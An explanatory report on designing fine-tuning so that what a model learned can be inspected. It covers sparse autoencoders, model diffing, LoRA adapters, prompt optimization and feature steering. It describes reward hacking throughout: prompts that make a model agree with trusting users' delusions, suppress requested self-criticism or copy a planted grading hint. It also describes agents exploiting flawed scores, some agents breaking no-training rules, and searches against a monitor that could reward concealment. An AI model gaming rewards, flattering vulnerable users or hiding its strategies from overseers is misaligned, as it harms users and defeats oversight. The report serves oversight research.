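# Designing training so that what a model learned can be inspected afterward

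## What fine-tuning changes and how the change can be confined

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model that has already been trained. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to make a model better at mathematics or programming, or to change how it answers dangerous requests. They know which data they used and how the model scores afterward, but it is much harder to find out what the model learned, because that is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. An overseer, meaning anyone whose job is to check a training run (staff, an outside evaluator, a customer, a regulator), usually has to test the finished model and hope that the tests cover whatever went wrong.

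Researchers have tried two ways to make what a model learns in fine-tuning easier to inspect. One is to choose, before training starts, a part of the model that people can examine, and let only that part change. The other is to let the whole model change and then compare its internals before and after training. Both depend on a few facts about how language models compute.

### Weights, layers and the residual stream

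A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. The numbers that govern this computation are the model's weights, or parameters, and most of them sit in large matrices. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 7.6 billion.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. For each token the model keeps a running vector, a list of 12,288 numbers in GPT-3's case. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which the layers communicate. Each layer multiplies the vector by its own matrices, computes something from the result and adds its output back in:

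h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information from one token to another, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token's vector at a time. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. A layer can erase something only by adding its negative. Researchers can also add a vector of their own, called a steering vector, to shift the model's behaviour, and the later layers process it like any other contribution.

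### Learning from examples and learning from scores

Call the model as it stood before a given training run the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that model learns to imitate example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y, training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log π(next token of y | x and the tokens of y so far)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward R(y), and training moves the weights in the direction

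Σ ∇ log π(next token of y | x and the tokens of y so far) · R(y)

Here ∇ log π is the change to the weights that most quickly makes a token more likely, and the reward sets how strongly to apply it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts the SFT and RL formulas side by side, and they are very similar. The methods differ in what an overseer can check. SFT uses answers fixed before training, so a person with access can read them. In RL the model generates the material during training, and the main thing to check is the scoring rule.

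Models trained with RL tend to exploit flaws in the scoring rule, raising their score without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. For example, if the rule rewards a program for passing a set of tests, a model can earn full marks either by writing a good program or by writing one that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Anatomy of Alignment* that after the usual kind of training, the new behaviour and the old abilities share the same parameters, which makes the cause of such a fault hard to find.

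### Why subtracting one model from another explains little

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. The change is easy to compute by subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights afterward. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) notes that the result contains as many numbers as the model itself.

A bigger problem than length is that the individual numbers are hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues show that one could rotate the whole residual stream, by rotating every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. A given number in the residual stream vector, such as the 517th, therefore need not represent anything. The neurons inside the MLPs look more promising as units, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly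 unrelated concepts. The size of a weight change also doesn't show how important it is, because a small change may matter only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) produced 4,760 modifications of a model. Each made the model bring up a particular topic, such as professional basketball, only if the user's message opened with a secret code. They then trained a small add-on that makes a modified model name its own topic. On 100 held-out modifications, the add-on's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for one model, compared with 1.21 when the modified model was asked what it had learned without the add-on. This shows that the information is in the weights and that a trained tool can extract it. But the same add-on scored only 1.25 on modifications that came from training on news stories, and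 a version trained to name the secret code got none of 100 right. The add-on is also a set of trained weights that nobody can read, so an overseer who relies on it has to trust it without being able to check how it works.

### Features and their labels

Researchers who study the insides of models look for better units than single weights or neurons. In practice, a feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a language, a tone of flattery or computer code. Barez and colleagues also require that activity along the direction predict the concept and causally affect how the concept figures in the model's behaviour.

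The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers train separately on recordings of a model's activity. Its encoder turns an activity vector x into a much longer list f, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

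‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, so most entries of f are zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. α sets the strength of this second penalty. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the SAE that Ferrao and colleagues used with a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, each token activated an average of 73 features out of tens of thousands.

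The reconstruction is never perfect, so an overseer who reads features is reading an approximation, and whatever the reconstruction leaves out belongs to no feature. Barez and colleagues list further faults: some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some general features fail to activate because a narrower one has absorbed their direction. They also warn that a direction that controls a model's refusals, for example, may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

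An SAE identifies its features only by number. Naming tens of thousands of them by hand is impractical, so researchers use a language model. In the procedure described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers run a large body of text through the model being studied, record where each feature activates, and show those passages to a language model, which writes a short description. They then score the description by testing whether a language model can use it to predict where the feature will activate. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the method goes back to 2023 work by Bills and colleagues on labelling neurons. The 2025 paper's own run over 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for scoring.

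Scores matter because many labels are poor. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that discards every feature whose label predicts its activity too inaccurately. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, argue that labels based on outside observation are superficial. Even when such a label scores well, it describes only which texts activate a feature, while an overseer of a training run wants to know how the model's answers change when training increases the feature's activity.

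### Reviewing a model as programmers review code

After an update, programmers usually read the diff, a list of the lines added or removed, rather than the whole program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of doing the same with neural networks, called "model diffing", to OpenAI's Clarity team, led by Chris Olah, in 2018. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger brought the idea to a wider audience in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), which described a systematic comparison of models at the level of concepts. Making this comparison during training would let developers follow a model's development "in a way which is inspectable to the overseer".

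Hubinger stresses that *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives his own interpretation of Olah. The post also quotes a warning from Olah and his coauthors, relevant to all work of this kind, that training a model to look good under the inspection tool may produce a model that fools the tool.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic took up the idea in October 2024. They wrote that one might review a model's safety by looking at what has changed since the last deployed version, "just as we review software in terms of incremental diffs." They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes two models with one shared set of features. They had some reason for optimism, since other researchers had found that SAEs trained on a base model largely still work on its fine-tuned version. This suggests that fine-tuning makes a modest number of changes and leaves the rest stable.

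Unlike a software diff, which lists every changed line, a comparison of features lists only the changes that the tool can represent.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) later used the term more loosely in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, to mean finding differences in how two models behave. They report that a method in which a language model describes those differences does about as well as one that uses an SAE. This is a fair challenge to the more elaborate tools, at least for behaviour that shows up in ordinary answers. It is a weaker challenge for the secret-code habits that Goel and colleagues planted. When Goel's group put 20 ordinary questions to each modified model and had another model guess the topic from the replies, the guesses scored 1.38 out of 5.

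### Confining the change to an adapter

Restricting the change in advance brings back the completeness that a comparison lacks. If every weight outside a chosen part stays frozen, whatever the model learned has to be in that part. Often the part is an adapter, a small set of new weights that developers add to a frozen model. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced at Microsoft to save memory and storage; oversight had nothing to do with it. For a frozen weight matrix W, LoRA uses

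W' = W + AB

where training changes only A and B. If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The shared inner dimension r is the adapter's rank.

Full fine-tuning can change all 8,000 entries of a matrix with 100 rows and 80 columns. A rank-1 adapter for the same matrix trains 180 numbers, 100 in the column A and 80 in the row B, and a rank-4 adapter trains 720. In general, a rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix trains r(d + k) numbers instead of dk, and the saving grows with the size of the matrix. A square matrix as wide as GPT-3's residual stream has about 151 million entries, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 24,576.

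In a rank-1 adapter, B reduces the incoming vector to one number, which measures how far the input points in a certain direction, and A multiplies that number by a fixed output vector. The adapter therefore responds to only one input direction and writes along only one output direction, however large the matrix beside it. A higher-rank adapter adds up the outputs of several such input-output pairs.

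Hu and colleagues start one of the two matrices at zero, so that AB is zero and training begins from the base model. After training, a developer can compute W + AB once and store the sum, which makes the adapted model as fast as the original. Merging matters for oversight because a merged model looks like any other file of weights, and an overseer also needs the base model to recover the adapter's contribution.

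Confining the change this way need not hurt performance much. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million LoRA parameters in RoBERTa-base and reached an average score of 87.2, while earlier work had reported 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million parameters. But training fewer parameters hardly makes the change easier to interpret, because nothing labels what each one does.

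### Measuring the cost, and four questions

To compare restricted methods across tasks it helps to ask what share of full fine-tuning's gain each one keeps:

recovery = (restricted − base) / (full − base)

Morris and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average score was 40.3 before training, 55.2 after full fine-tuning, and 53.2 after training only 196 parameters. The smaller update therefore recovered 12.9 of the 14.9 points gained by full fine-tuning, or 87%. This ratio is unreliable when the full gain is small. On GSM8K, the easiest of the six, the three scores were 88.2, 91.7 and 92.2, so recovery was 114% although the two methods differed by only half a point. Recovery also covers only what the benchmark measures, so a method can recover the whole gain while damaging some other ability.

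Four questions settle how much an overseer gets from any of these methods.

1. What holds the change? It may be a text, a vector, an adapter, a selection of the original weights or all of them.
2. Is all of the change held there? With a frozen base model the answer is yes by construction, provided the model really stayed frozen. Checking that takes other tools, such as cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file. A comparison after full fine-tuning carries no such guarantee.
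3. Can a person read it? A small object can still be opaque, and a label can be wrong. Even an adapter that somebody understands completely acts through frozen layers that nobody does.
4. How much performance is lost? Recovery gives the answer where the researchers also ran full fine-tuning on the same task. Where they did not, the cost of the restriction is unknown.

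## Learning stored in a written prompt

Ordinary text is the easiest thing to inspect. Developers usually give a chat model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions it receives before every conversation, and better instructions often raise its scores. Prompt optimization automates the search for better instructions, changing only the prompt while the model's weights stay frozen.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested whether storing a model's learning in a written prompt makes reward hacking easier to catch and remove. In their post about the research, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, they call methods that store training updates in a form people can read "legible learning."

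### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), an algorithm that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*. It needs two language models: an executor, which does the task, and an optimizer, which edits the executor's system prompt. The executor here was Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the optimizer was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, depending on the run. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, which at the start contains one simple prompt, and repeats these steps:

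1. Pick a prompt from the pool and have the executor answer ten training tasks with it.
2. Score each answer with the reward function.
3. Show the optimizer the prompt, the tasks, the answers and their rewards, and ask for a better prompt.
4. Run the executor on the same ten tasks with the new prompt, and discard the prompt if the average reward does not rise.
5. Otherwise, score the new prompt on 50 validation tasks and add it to the pool.

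Once the budget runs out, which in these experiments happened after 1,000 scored answers, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation reward.

In step 1, GEPA records which prompts score highest on each validation task, then picks one of them with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it leads. A prompt that does poorly on average but leads on a few unusual tasks therefore stays in the pool, and later prompts can build on it. Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with always revising the current best prompt. On four benchmarks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.44 points, while the simpler rule raised it by 6.05.

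### Three environments with a flawed reward

Biddulph and Carroll built three environments in which the search maximises what they call the proxy reward, which they designed to differ from the true reward a developer would want.

Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Half of the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the model earns the reward only by giving that answer. On the other questions, the correct answer earns the reward. One hinted question asks for the father of Zeus and comes with a snippet of Python code, supposedly the grading function, that accepts only "D", which is Apollo. Other hints include a black square next to an option or a user who believes a particular answer is correct.

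In Targeted Sycophancy, a simulated user asks about a delusional idea, such as being followed by the same black car on every street. The message includes summaries of the user's earlier conversations, which show whether the user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. If the user is trusting, the reward measures how fully the model agrees. If the user is sceptical, the model is rewarded for a sensible reply that shows empathy, points out the lack of evidence, offers a more realistic explanation, teaches relevant facts and suggests talking to a human.

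In Word Chain, the user asks the model for a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a set phrase, such as "fast food", and for as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. The model that grades the chain also reads these reasons, so honest self-criticism lowers the score.

A model's written reasoning is least likely to reveal a hack that the model can carry out without working anything out in writing. Biddulph and Carroll chose all three hacks to fit this description, so the comparison favours prompts. They expect prompts to be only about as revealing as written reasoning for elaborate exploits in programming tasks, which models tend to plan in writing.

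### How often the text gives the hack away

For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same Qwen model with RL on the same flawed rewards. For each answer in which a model hacked, they asked GPT-5 whether the hack was stated in the system prompt (for the prompted models) or in the reasoning before the answer (for the RL models). They compared models that hacked at similar rates, because a model that rarely hacks may do so by accident and have no strategy to state.

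The gap was widest in Word Chain. Among models that hacked often, GPT-5 found the hack in 93% of cases when it read prompts from runs that had asked for hacks, and in 1% when it read RL reasoning. In Targeted Sycophancy, the reasoning of RL models that hacked at least 80% of the time revealed the hack in 45% of cases. That figure depends on the judge, and Biddulph and Carroll estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have put it at about 75%, still clearly below the rate for prompts. The gap was smaller in Hinted MMLU, where Qwen often mentions the hint even before any training, whether or not it uses it.

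The two judges disagreed on 18% of the reasoning texts but only 4.2% of the prompts, largely because a hack in a prompt is usually written as an instruction. Reasoning is more ambiguous. For example, one RL model wrote that the user believed the answer was A and that it needed to understand why, then answered A without giving the user's belief as its reason.

The 93% figure needs a qualification. In three of the four versions of the experiment, Biddulph and Carroll told the optimizer to write reward-hacking strategies into the prompt, because the optimizer models otherwise seemed to avoid suggesting them. Without that instruction, GEPA found the hacks in Targeted Sycophancy and Word Chain much less often. Only one run in each environment reached a hacking rate above 60%, and in the Word Chain run GPT-5 found the hack in the prompt in only 32% of cases. One run is weak evidence, but it most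 closely matches the situation of a developer who optimizes a prompt without suspecting that the reward is flawed.

A prompt can also make a model's behavior look worse than it is. In one version of Hinted MMLU, the conversation contains an earlier wrong answer from the assistant, and the user adds, "Don't anchor on your previous response". GEPA's prompts included an instruction to repeat the earlier answer anyway, but the executor often followed the user instead. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted the user's sentence, the average reward for one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87. They could learn which strategy the search had found by reading the prompt, but they had to run the model to learn how often it followed that strategy.

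### The sycophancy prompt, before and after cleaning

The highest-scoring prompt in Targeted Sycophancy is about 3,500 characters long. It starts with instructions to judge from the user's history how much the user trusts AI. "Believers" are users who act on AI advice without checking it. When replying to them, the executor must open with something like "Absolutely", confirm that their intuition is correct, cite quantum physics or parapsychology in support, and never suggest a psychological explanation. With "skeptics", it must express sympathy, say plainly that no credible evidence supports the idea, and advise them to see a doctor or therapist.

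With this prompt, the executor agreed with the delusions of 92% of the trusting users. Its proxy reward was 0.83 and its true reward was 0.46. Anyone who reads the prompt can see what is wrong with it, without special tools or training.

They can also delete the offending part, which Biddulph and Carroll call prompt sanitization. In their experiments, Gemini 3 Pro did the editing in place of a human. It edited another sycophancy prompt with the same two-way structure, removing the instructions for sorting users and for agreeing with the trusting ones. The instructions for treating sceptics remained and now applied to everyone.

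On average, cleaning lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and reduced hacking. In Word Chain, hacking fell from 47% to 25% and the true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49. About half of the hacking remained, even though Gemini had a description of the exact hack. With only a general definition of reward hacking, Gemini did about as well in the other two environments, but in Word Chain hacking fell only to 43%. Gemini treated "Do NOT include critique" as a harmless formatting rule because it had no information that users had asked for a critique. A human editor who knew the task would probably have caught this.

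The cleaned prompts still contain things an overseer might object to. The surviving sycophancy instructions match the scoring criteria for sceptical users almost one for one, and Biddulph and Carroll warn that sending every user to talk to a human would be undesirable. One cleaned Word Chain prompt still recommends joining almost any two words with "the", as in AIRCRAFT → THE → COMPLETION, and describes such plain word pairs as "acceptable and high-scoring". These pairs are not set phrases, so this looks like a second flaw in the grader. Gemini left the advice in because its definition of the hack covered only missing self-criticism, but a careful reader can find it because it is written in plain English.

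### What a readable prompt leaves out

A prompt records only what the search added to the base model, so it may not mention hacks that the model already had. Biddulph and Carroll saw this in an early version of Word Chain, in which the user asked the model to judge its links with a "ruthlessly critical eye". Qwen rarely criticised itself whatever its system prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't need to forbid criticism. The hack appeared in the prompts only after Biddulph and Carroll strengthened the user's request. An overseer who finds nothing wrong in a prompt therefore learns little about the model that will use it.

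Some prompts also caused hacking indirectly, mostly after Gemini had cleaned them by removing the main instruction but missed a remnant. In Hinted MMLU, describing the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon like "Quantum" and "RFID" led the executor to support delusions with pseudoscience. Style alone can therefore bring back a hack, which is also a problem for training on labelled features. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human would notice such lines and remove them.

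An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that reading a prompt reveals its effects. They ran GEPA in reverse, searching for a prompt that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, while keeping the task description intact. The resulting prompt added a few pieces of trivia, such as that honey never spoils and dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10% because the model ended most answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. A reader would have noticed that the trivia was out of place but could hardly have predicted the drop in accuracy.

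Deleting lines from a prompt and measuring the effect is a better way to tell which ones matter. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini divide a prompt into small pieces and propose combinations to remove, and they kept the shortened prompts that had the highest reward for their length. In all three environments, they could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and GPT-5 found the hack in the shortened prompts as often as in the full ones.

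A prompt search does not always produce readable text. Optimizers that search over individual tokens find strings that work well but look like gibberish. GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them and nothing in the search rewards concealment. The search could begin to reward concealment if a developer discarded every prompt that a monitor flagged and kept searching, since the prompts most likely to remain would be those that cause the hack without stating it.

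### The cost compared with reinforcement learning

In two of the three environments, no prompt matched RL's reward. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that GEPA explores less well because it makes a few large changes, while RL takes many small steps. A single prompt also has limited room. However, RL needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many answers from the executor as GEPA did.

Their partial remedy is to train a model with RL first and use it as a teacher. The optimizer also sees the teacher's answer and its reward for each of the ten tasks in a batch, and is asked to write instructions that reproduce the teacher's behaviour. This raised the final reward in Word Chain by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain in Targeted Sycophancy was 0.04, within the noise for so few runs, and there was no gain in Hinted MMLU. Showing the optimizer the teacher's reasoning as well never helped significantly, so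 the method could also work with teachers whose reasoning is missing or unreadable.

Using an RL-trained teacher removes the savings, because the developer still has to run RL. This approach is more useful to someone who already has an RL-trained model and wants to know what it learned. The sycophancy prompt with the "Believers" came from a run with a teacher, and it openly describes a strategy that the RL models rarely spelled out in their reasoning. But the prompt describes a policy that earns similar rewards, and the teacher may have learned other things that the prompt leaves out. If the prompted model scores lower than its teacher, the prompt is certainly missing something.

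Agrawal and colleagues came to the much more favourable conclusion that GEPA can outperform RL. Using Qwen3 8B, a smaller model, they compared GEPA on six tasks with GRPO, a common RL method that scores several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones.

| Task | Base model | RL (GRPO) | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
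| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

Differences in the experiments explain much of the disagreement. In Agrawal's tests, the optimizer received both scores and written feedback, such as which documents the system had failed to find or which of the user's constraints an answer had broken. RL learned from the scores alone. Biddulph and Carroll's optimizer normally received only the rewards.

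The tasks also gave prompts more to explain. Four of the six used systems that call a model several times. On HotpotQA, the starting prompt for one step only told the model to produce a query from a question and a summary. The optimized prompt added that the query should find documents the first search had missed. A written explanation can fix this kind of problem immediately. On the two mathematics tasks, where a single model solves the problem directly, GEPA roughly matched RL on one and did worse on the other.

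The budgets also differed, and each group's favoured its own conclusion. Agrawal's group stopped RL at 24,000 answers per task and gave GEPA between 1,839 and 7,051. Biddulph and Carroll ran RL until it stopped improving, which took roughly 20,000 to 160,000 answers, and gave GEPA 1,000. Only Biddulph and Carroll's optimizers had to write instructions for misbehaviour, which these models seemed reluctant to do.

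### Weights that an agent writes by hand

Prompt optimization leaves the model that runs the prompt as opaque as before. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, tried to make the whole network readable. In their method, an AI agent sets a small transformer's weights directly in code, without training. An evaluation script reports the model's accuracy on 200 examples, and the agent revises the weights, usually for 30 to 50 rounds.

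A separate auditing agent then checks every saved model and the logs for hidden training, other broken rules and edits a human could not understand. The few models that fail do not count towards the results. The audit comes after the search, so it does not block an edit as the agent makes it.

The agent Claude Opus 5.5 got perfect scores on new examples in all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting digits and multiplying numbers. It usually translated a textbook method into weights. For example, to find the greatest common divisor of A and B, its network repeatedly replaces the pair with |A − B| and the smaller number until one is zero. Half of the tasks needed at most 166 parameters.

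Language tasks were harder. The best model for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative relies on 1,515 word patterns that the agent wrote by hand, plus a crude rule for negation. The agent's models for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing did worse than a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

Mehta and colleagues also tested whether the models were as understandable as they looked. Opus 5.5 described each task's best model in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description alone. The rebuilt models again scored 100% on the algorithmic tasks and lost about 1.4 points on the language tasks. This is stronger evidence than an auditor's opinion, though language models both wrote and read the descriptions.

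The rules against training were followed less well. The software could not stop an agent from fitting weights to the data, so the researchers later reran each model's code on altered data to see whether the weights changed. They found no violations for Opus. For Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, 50 of the 1,341 saved models had weights that depended on the correct answers, and another 215 could not be checked.

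In a separate experiment, the agent wrote features for an ordinary regression that predicted brain activity in people listening to stories. The correlation between the predictions and the recordings jumped from 0.067 to 0.104, well above the 0.079 reached with features from GPT-2 XL, a trained language model. When the researchers read the new features, they found that the features recorded only each word's position in the story. This worked because the brain signal started high and ended low in every scan, whatever the story was about. The agent had found a flaw in the score, as GEPA did in Word Chain, and the researchers could see it because the model was readable.

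### Answers to the four questions

Prompt optimization stores everything learned in the system prompt, as long as the executor's weights stay frozen. A person can read the prompt in a few minutes, although the effects of some phrases are hard to foresee. Measured against RL instead of full fine-tuning, recovery was below 100% in two of Biddulph and Carroll's three environments and 261% for the average of Agrawal's six tasks. Both groups' main RL runs trained LoRA adapters, so how much performance prompt optimization gives up relative to full fine-tuning is mostly unknown. The exception is a simplified version of HoVer on which Agrawal's group let RL change every weight, and GEPA, their prompt optimizer, also performed better there.

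With hand-written weights, the change is the whole network, and a short description was enough to rebuild it. Mehta and colleagues did not train networks on the same 17 tasks for comparison, so it is unknown how much performance is lost by writing the weights by hand, but the weak results on language suggest that the loss would be large for anything like a chat model.

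## Learning confined to labelled features

Ferrao and colleagues put the trainable part inside the model, rather than in a written prompt, and tried to keep it readable. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), freezes the model and trains an adapter that can only turn the features of a sparse autoencoder up or down. Since those features already have labels, an overseer should be able to read the result of training as a list of labelled changes, such as more bullet points or less flattery.

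### How the adapter works

The experiments used the chat versions of Gemma 2 with two and nine billion parameters, along with published SAEs from a collection called Gemma Scope. The smaller model's SAE has about 65,000 features and the larger model's about 16,000. In both models the adapter works at layer 12. For each token it takes the residual stream vector x and computes one number per feature:

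z = Wx + b

v = sign(z) · max(|z| − τ, 0)

Training determines W, b and a threshold τ for each feature. If an entry of z lies between −τ and τ, the adapter leaves the corresponding feature unchanged. Otherwise it raises or lowers the feature by the amount the entry is beyond the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an entry of 0.8 becomes 0.3, −0.8 becomes −0.3, and 0.2 becomes 0.

The adapter adds v to the SAE's own list of feature activity f, replaces any negative results with zero, and writes the difference back into the residual stream:

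x' = x + D(ReLU(f + v) − f)

D is again the SAE's decoder, and anything in x that the SAE fails to reconstruct passes through unchanged.

An early adapter that could only raise features steered an average of 930 per token. An adapter that could also lower them steered 360 and learned the task better. The final adapters steered 95 features per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model.

The adapter's matrix W has a row for every feature, each as long as the residual stream vector. For the 2B model that comes to about 150 million trainable parameters, though Ferrao and colleagues call the adapter lightweight. An overseer can see which features the adapter changes on a given token, but the rule that picks them is another opaque matrix.

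### Training on preferred and rejected answers

Despite its name, FSRL did not use RL on the model's own answers. The adapter learned from UltraFeedback, a fixed dataset that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one for each prompt. In the version used here, a reward model had rated the answers. The loss comes from *SimPO* (2024), by Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen:

L = −log σ(β · p(preferred) − β · p(rejected) − γ)

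Here p is the average log probability per token that the model gives an answer, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than the rejected one, and γ sets the target gap between them. FSRL adds a penalty on steering, α Σ |vᵢ|, like the one that keeps an SAE sparse.

With the settings used here (β = 10 and γ = 5), a model that assigned equal probability to both answers would have a loss of about 5.01. The 2B model started at 6.99 and the 9B model at 6.09.

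### Why this is a low-rank update that changes with the input

To steer a single feature on a token, the adapter multiplies x by one row of W to get a number, then adds the feature's direction, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. A rank-1 LoRA adapter also reads along one direction and writes along another, so steering 95 features is like using 95 such pairs of directions at once.

Ferrao and colleagues make this precise for a version without the step that removes negative values. As long as no feature crosses its threshold, the steered vector is

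x' = (I + A)x + c

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and c is a constant vector. The rank of A is at most the number of steered features. If a later part of the model multiplies x' by a matrix M, the result is (M + MA)x + Mc, exactly as if someone had added the low-rank matrix MA to M. LoRA applies the same update to every token, whereas here the update depends on which features the adapter steers. The directions it can write along are also fixed in advance, because they belong to the SAE.

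Much of the reduction in loss comes from adapting the vector to each input. When Ferrao and colleagues instead added one fixed vector to every token, the best version lowered the 2B model's loss only to 5.39.

### What the adapter relied on

To find out what the adapters had learned, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the feature labels into categories. "Alignment" features included honesty, ethics, flattery, harm and refusal. "Style" features included punctuation, lists, headings, code formatting and answer length. They then switched off the adapters' control of one category at a time and measured the loss again.

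| Preference loss (lower is better) | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Adapter without alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Adapter without style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Adapter without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the 2B model, removing the adapter's control over style features undid 58% of the improvement and brought the loss close to that of a model with no preference between the two answers. Removing its control over alignment features undid about 1%. The preference data was meant to teach the model which answers are better, but the adapter fit the data mostly by adjusting presentation, which Ferrao and colleagues call "style-hacking".

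The result for the 9B model is weaker. Style features still mattered about 5.5 times as much per feature as alignment features, but 55% of the improvement remained with both categories switched off. Most of what the larger adapter learned therefore lay outside the two categories that Ferrao and colleagues looked for.

### What it cost

Judged by the preference loss alone, the restriction did little harm. Full fine-tuning with the same loss function brought the 2B model's loss to 2.19, and the adapter, at 2.58, achieved 92% of that reduction. In the 9B model the adapter did better than full fine-tuning, with 2.46 against 2.74, but the two were trained on different data. The fully fine-tuned 9B model is a public one, and Meng, Xia and Chen state in *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* that they trained it on a version of UltraFeedback made for Gemma 2. The adapter was trained on a version made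 for Llama 3.

The answers themselves got much worse. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, the 2B model's win rate fell from 8.48% to 0.98% and the 9B model's from 34.71% to 0.20%. When asked for actors who had started their careers on Broadway, the steered 2B model ran its words together ("Here'sanextensivelist...") and scattered asterisks and underscores through the text.

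Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not change the style features. Win rates recovered a little, to 2.93% and 5.57%. They suspect the problem is that SimPO has no penalty for drifting too far from the base model. Without one, the adapter may push style features to extreme values. Lowering the learning rate did not help.

The paper also reports standard benchmarks, but several of its scores for the unmodified models are far from published ones. The comparison figures below come from Google's report, *Gemma 2* (2024), the SimPO model card, and *Control Reinforcement Learning*, in which Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) tested the same 2B chat model.

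| Unmodified model | Ferrao and colleagues | Published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 2B | 30.11 | 56.1 (*Gemma 2*) |
| MMLU, 9B | 33.86 | 72.3 (*Gemma 2*) |
| TruthfulQA, 2B | 55.77 | 43.72 (*Gemma 2*) |
| TruthfulQA, 9B | 61.02 | 50.27 (*Gemma 2*) |
| GSM8K, 2B | 53.45 | 54.62 (Cho and colleagues) |
| GSM8K, 9B | 75.73 | 87.4 (SimPO model card) |

Some gap between reported scores is normal, because scores depend on how the tester words the questions and reads the answers, but the MMLU gap is too big to ignore. The test has four options per question, so a score of 30 is barely better than the 25 expected from guessing. In Ferrao and colleagues' tests, the adapter raised MMLU from 30.11 to 41.95 in the 2B model, and full fine-tuning raised it from 33.86 to 58.24 in the 9B model. For that same fully fine-tuned 9B model, Meng, Xia and Chen report a slight fall, from 72.7 to 72.2.

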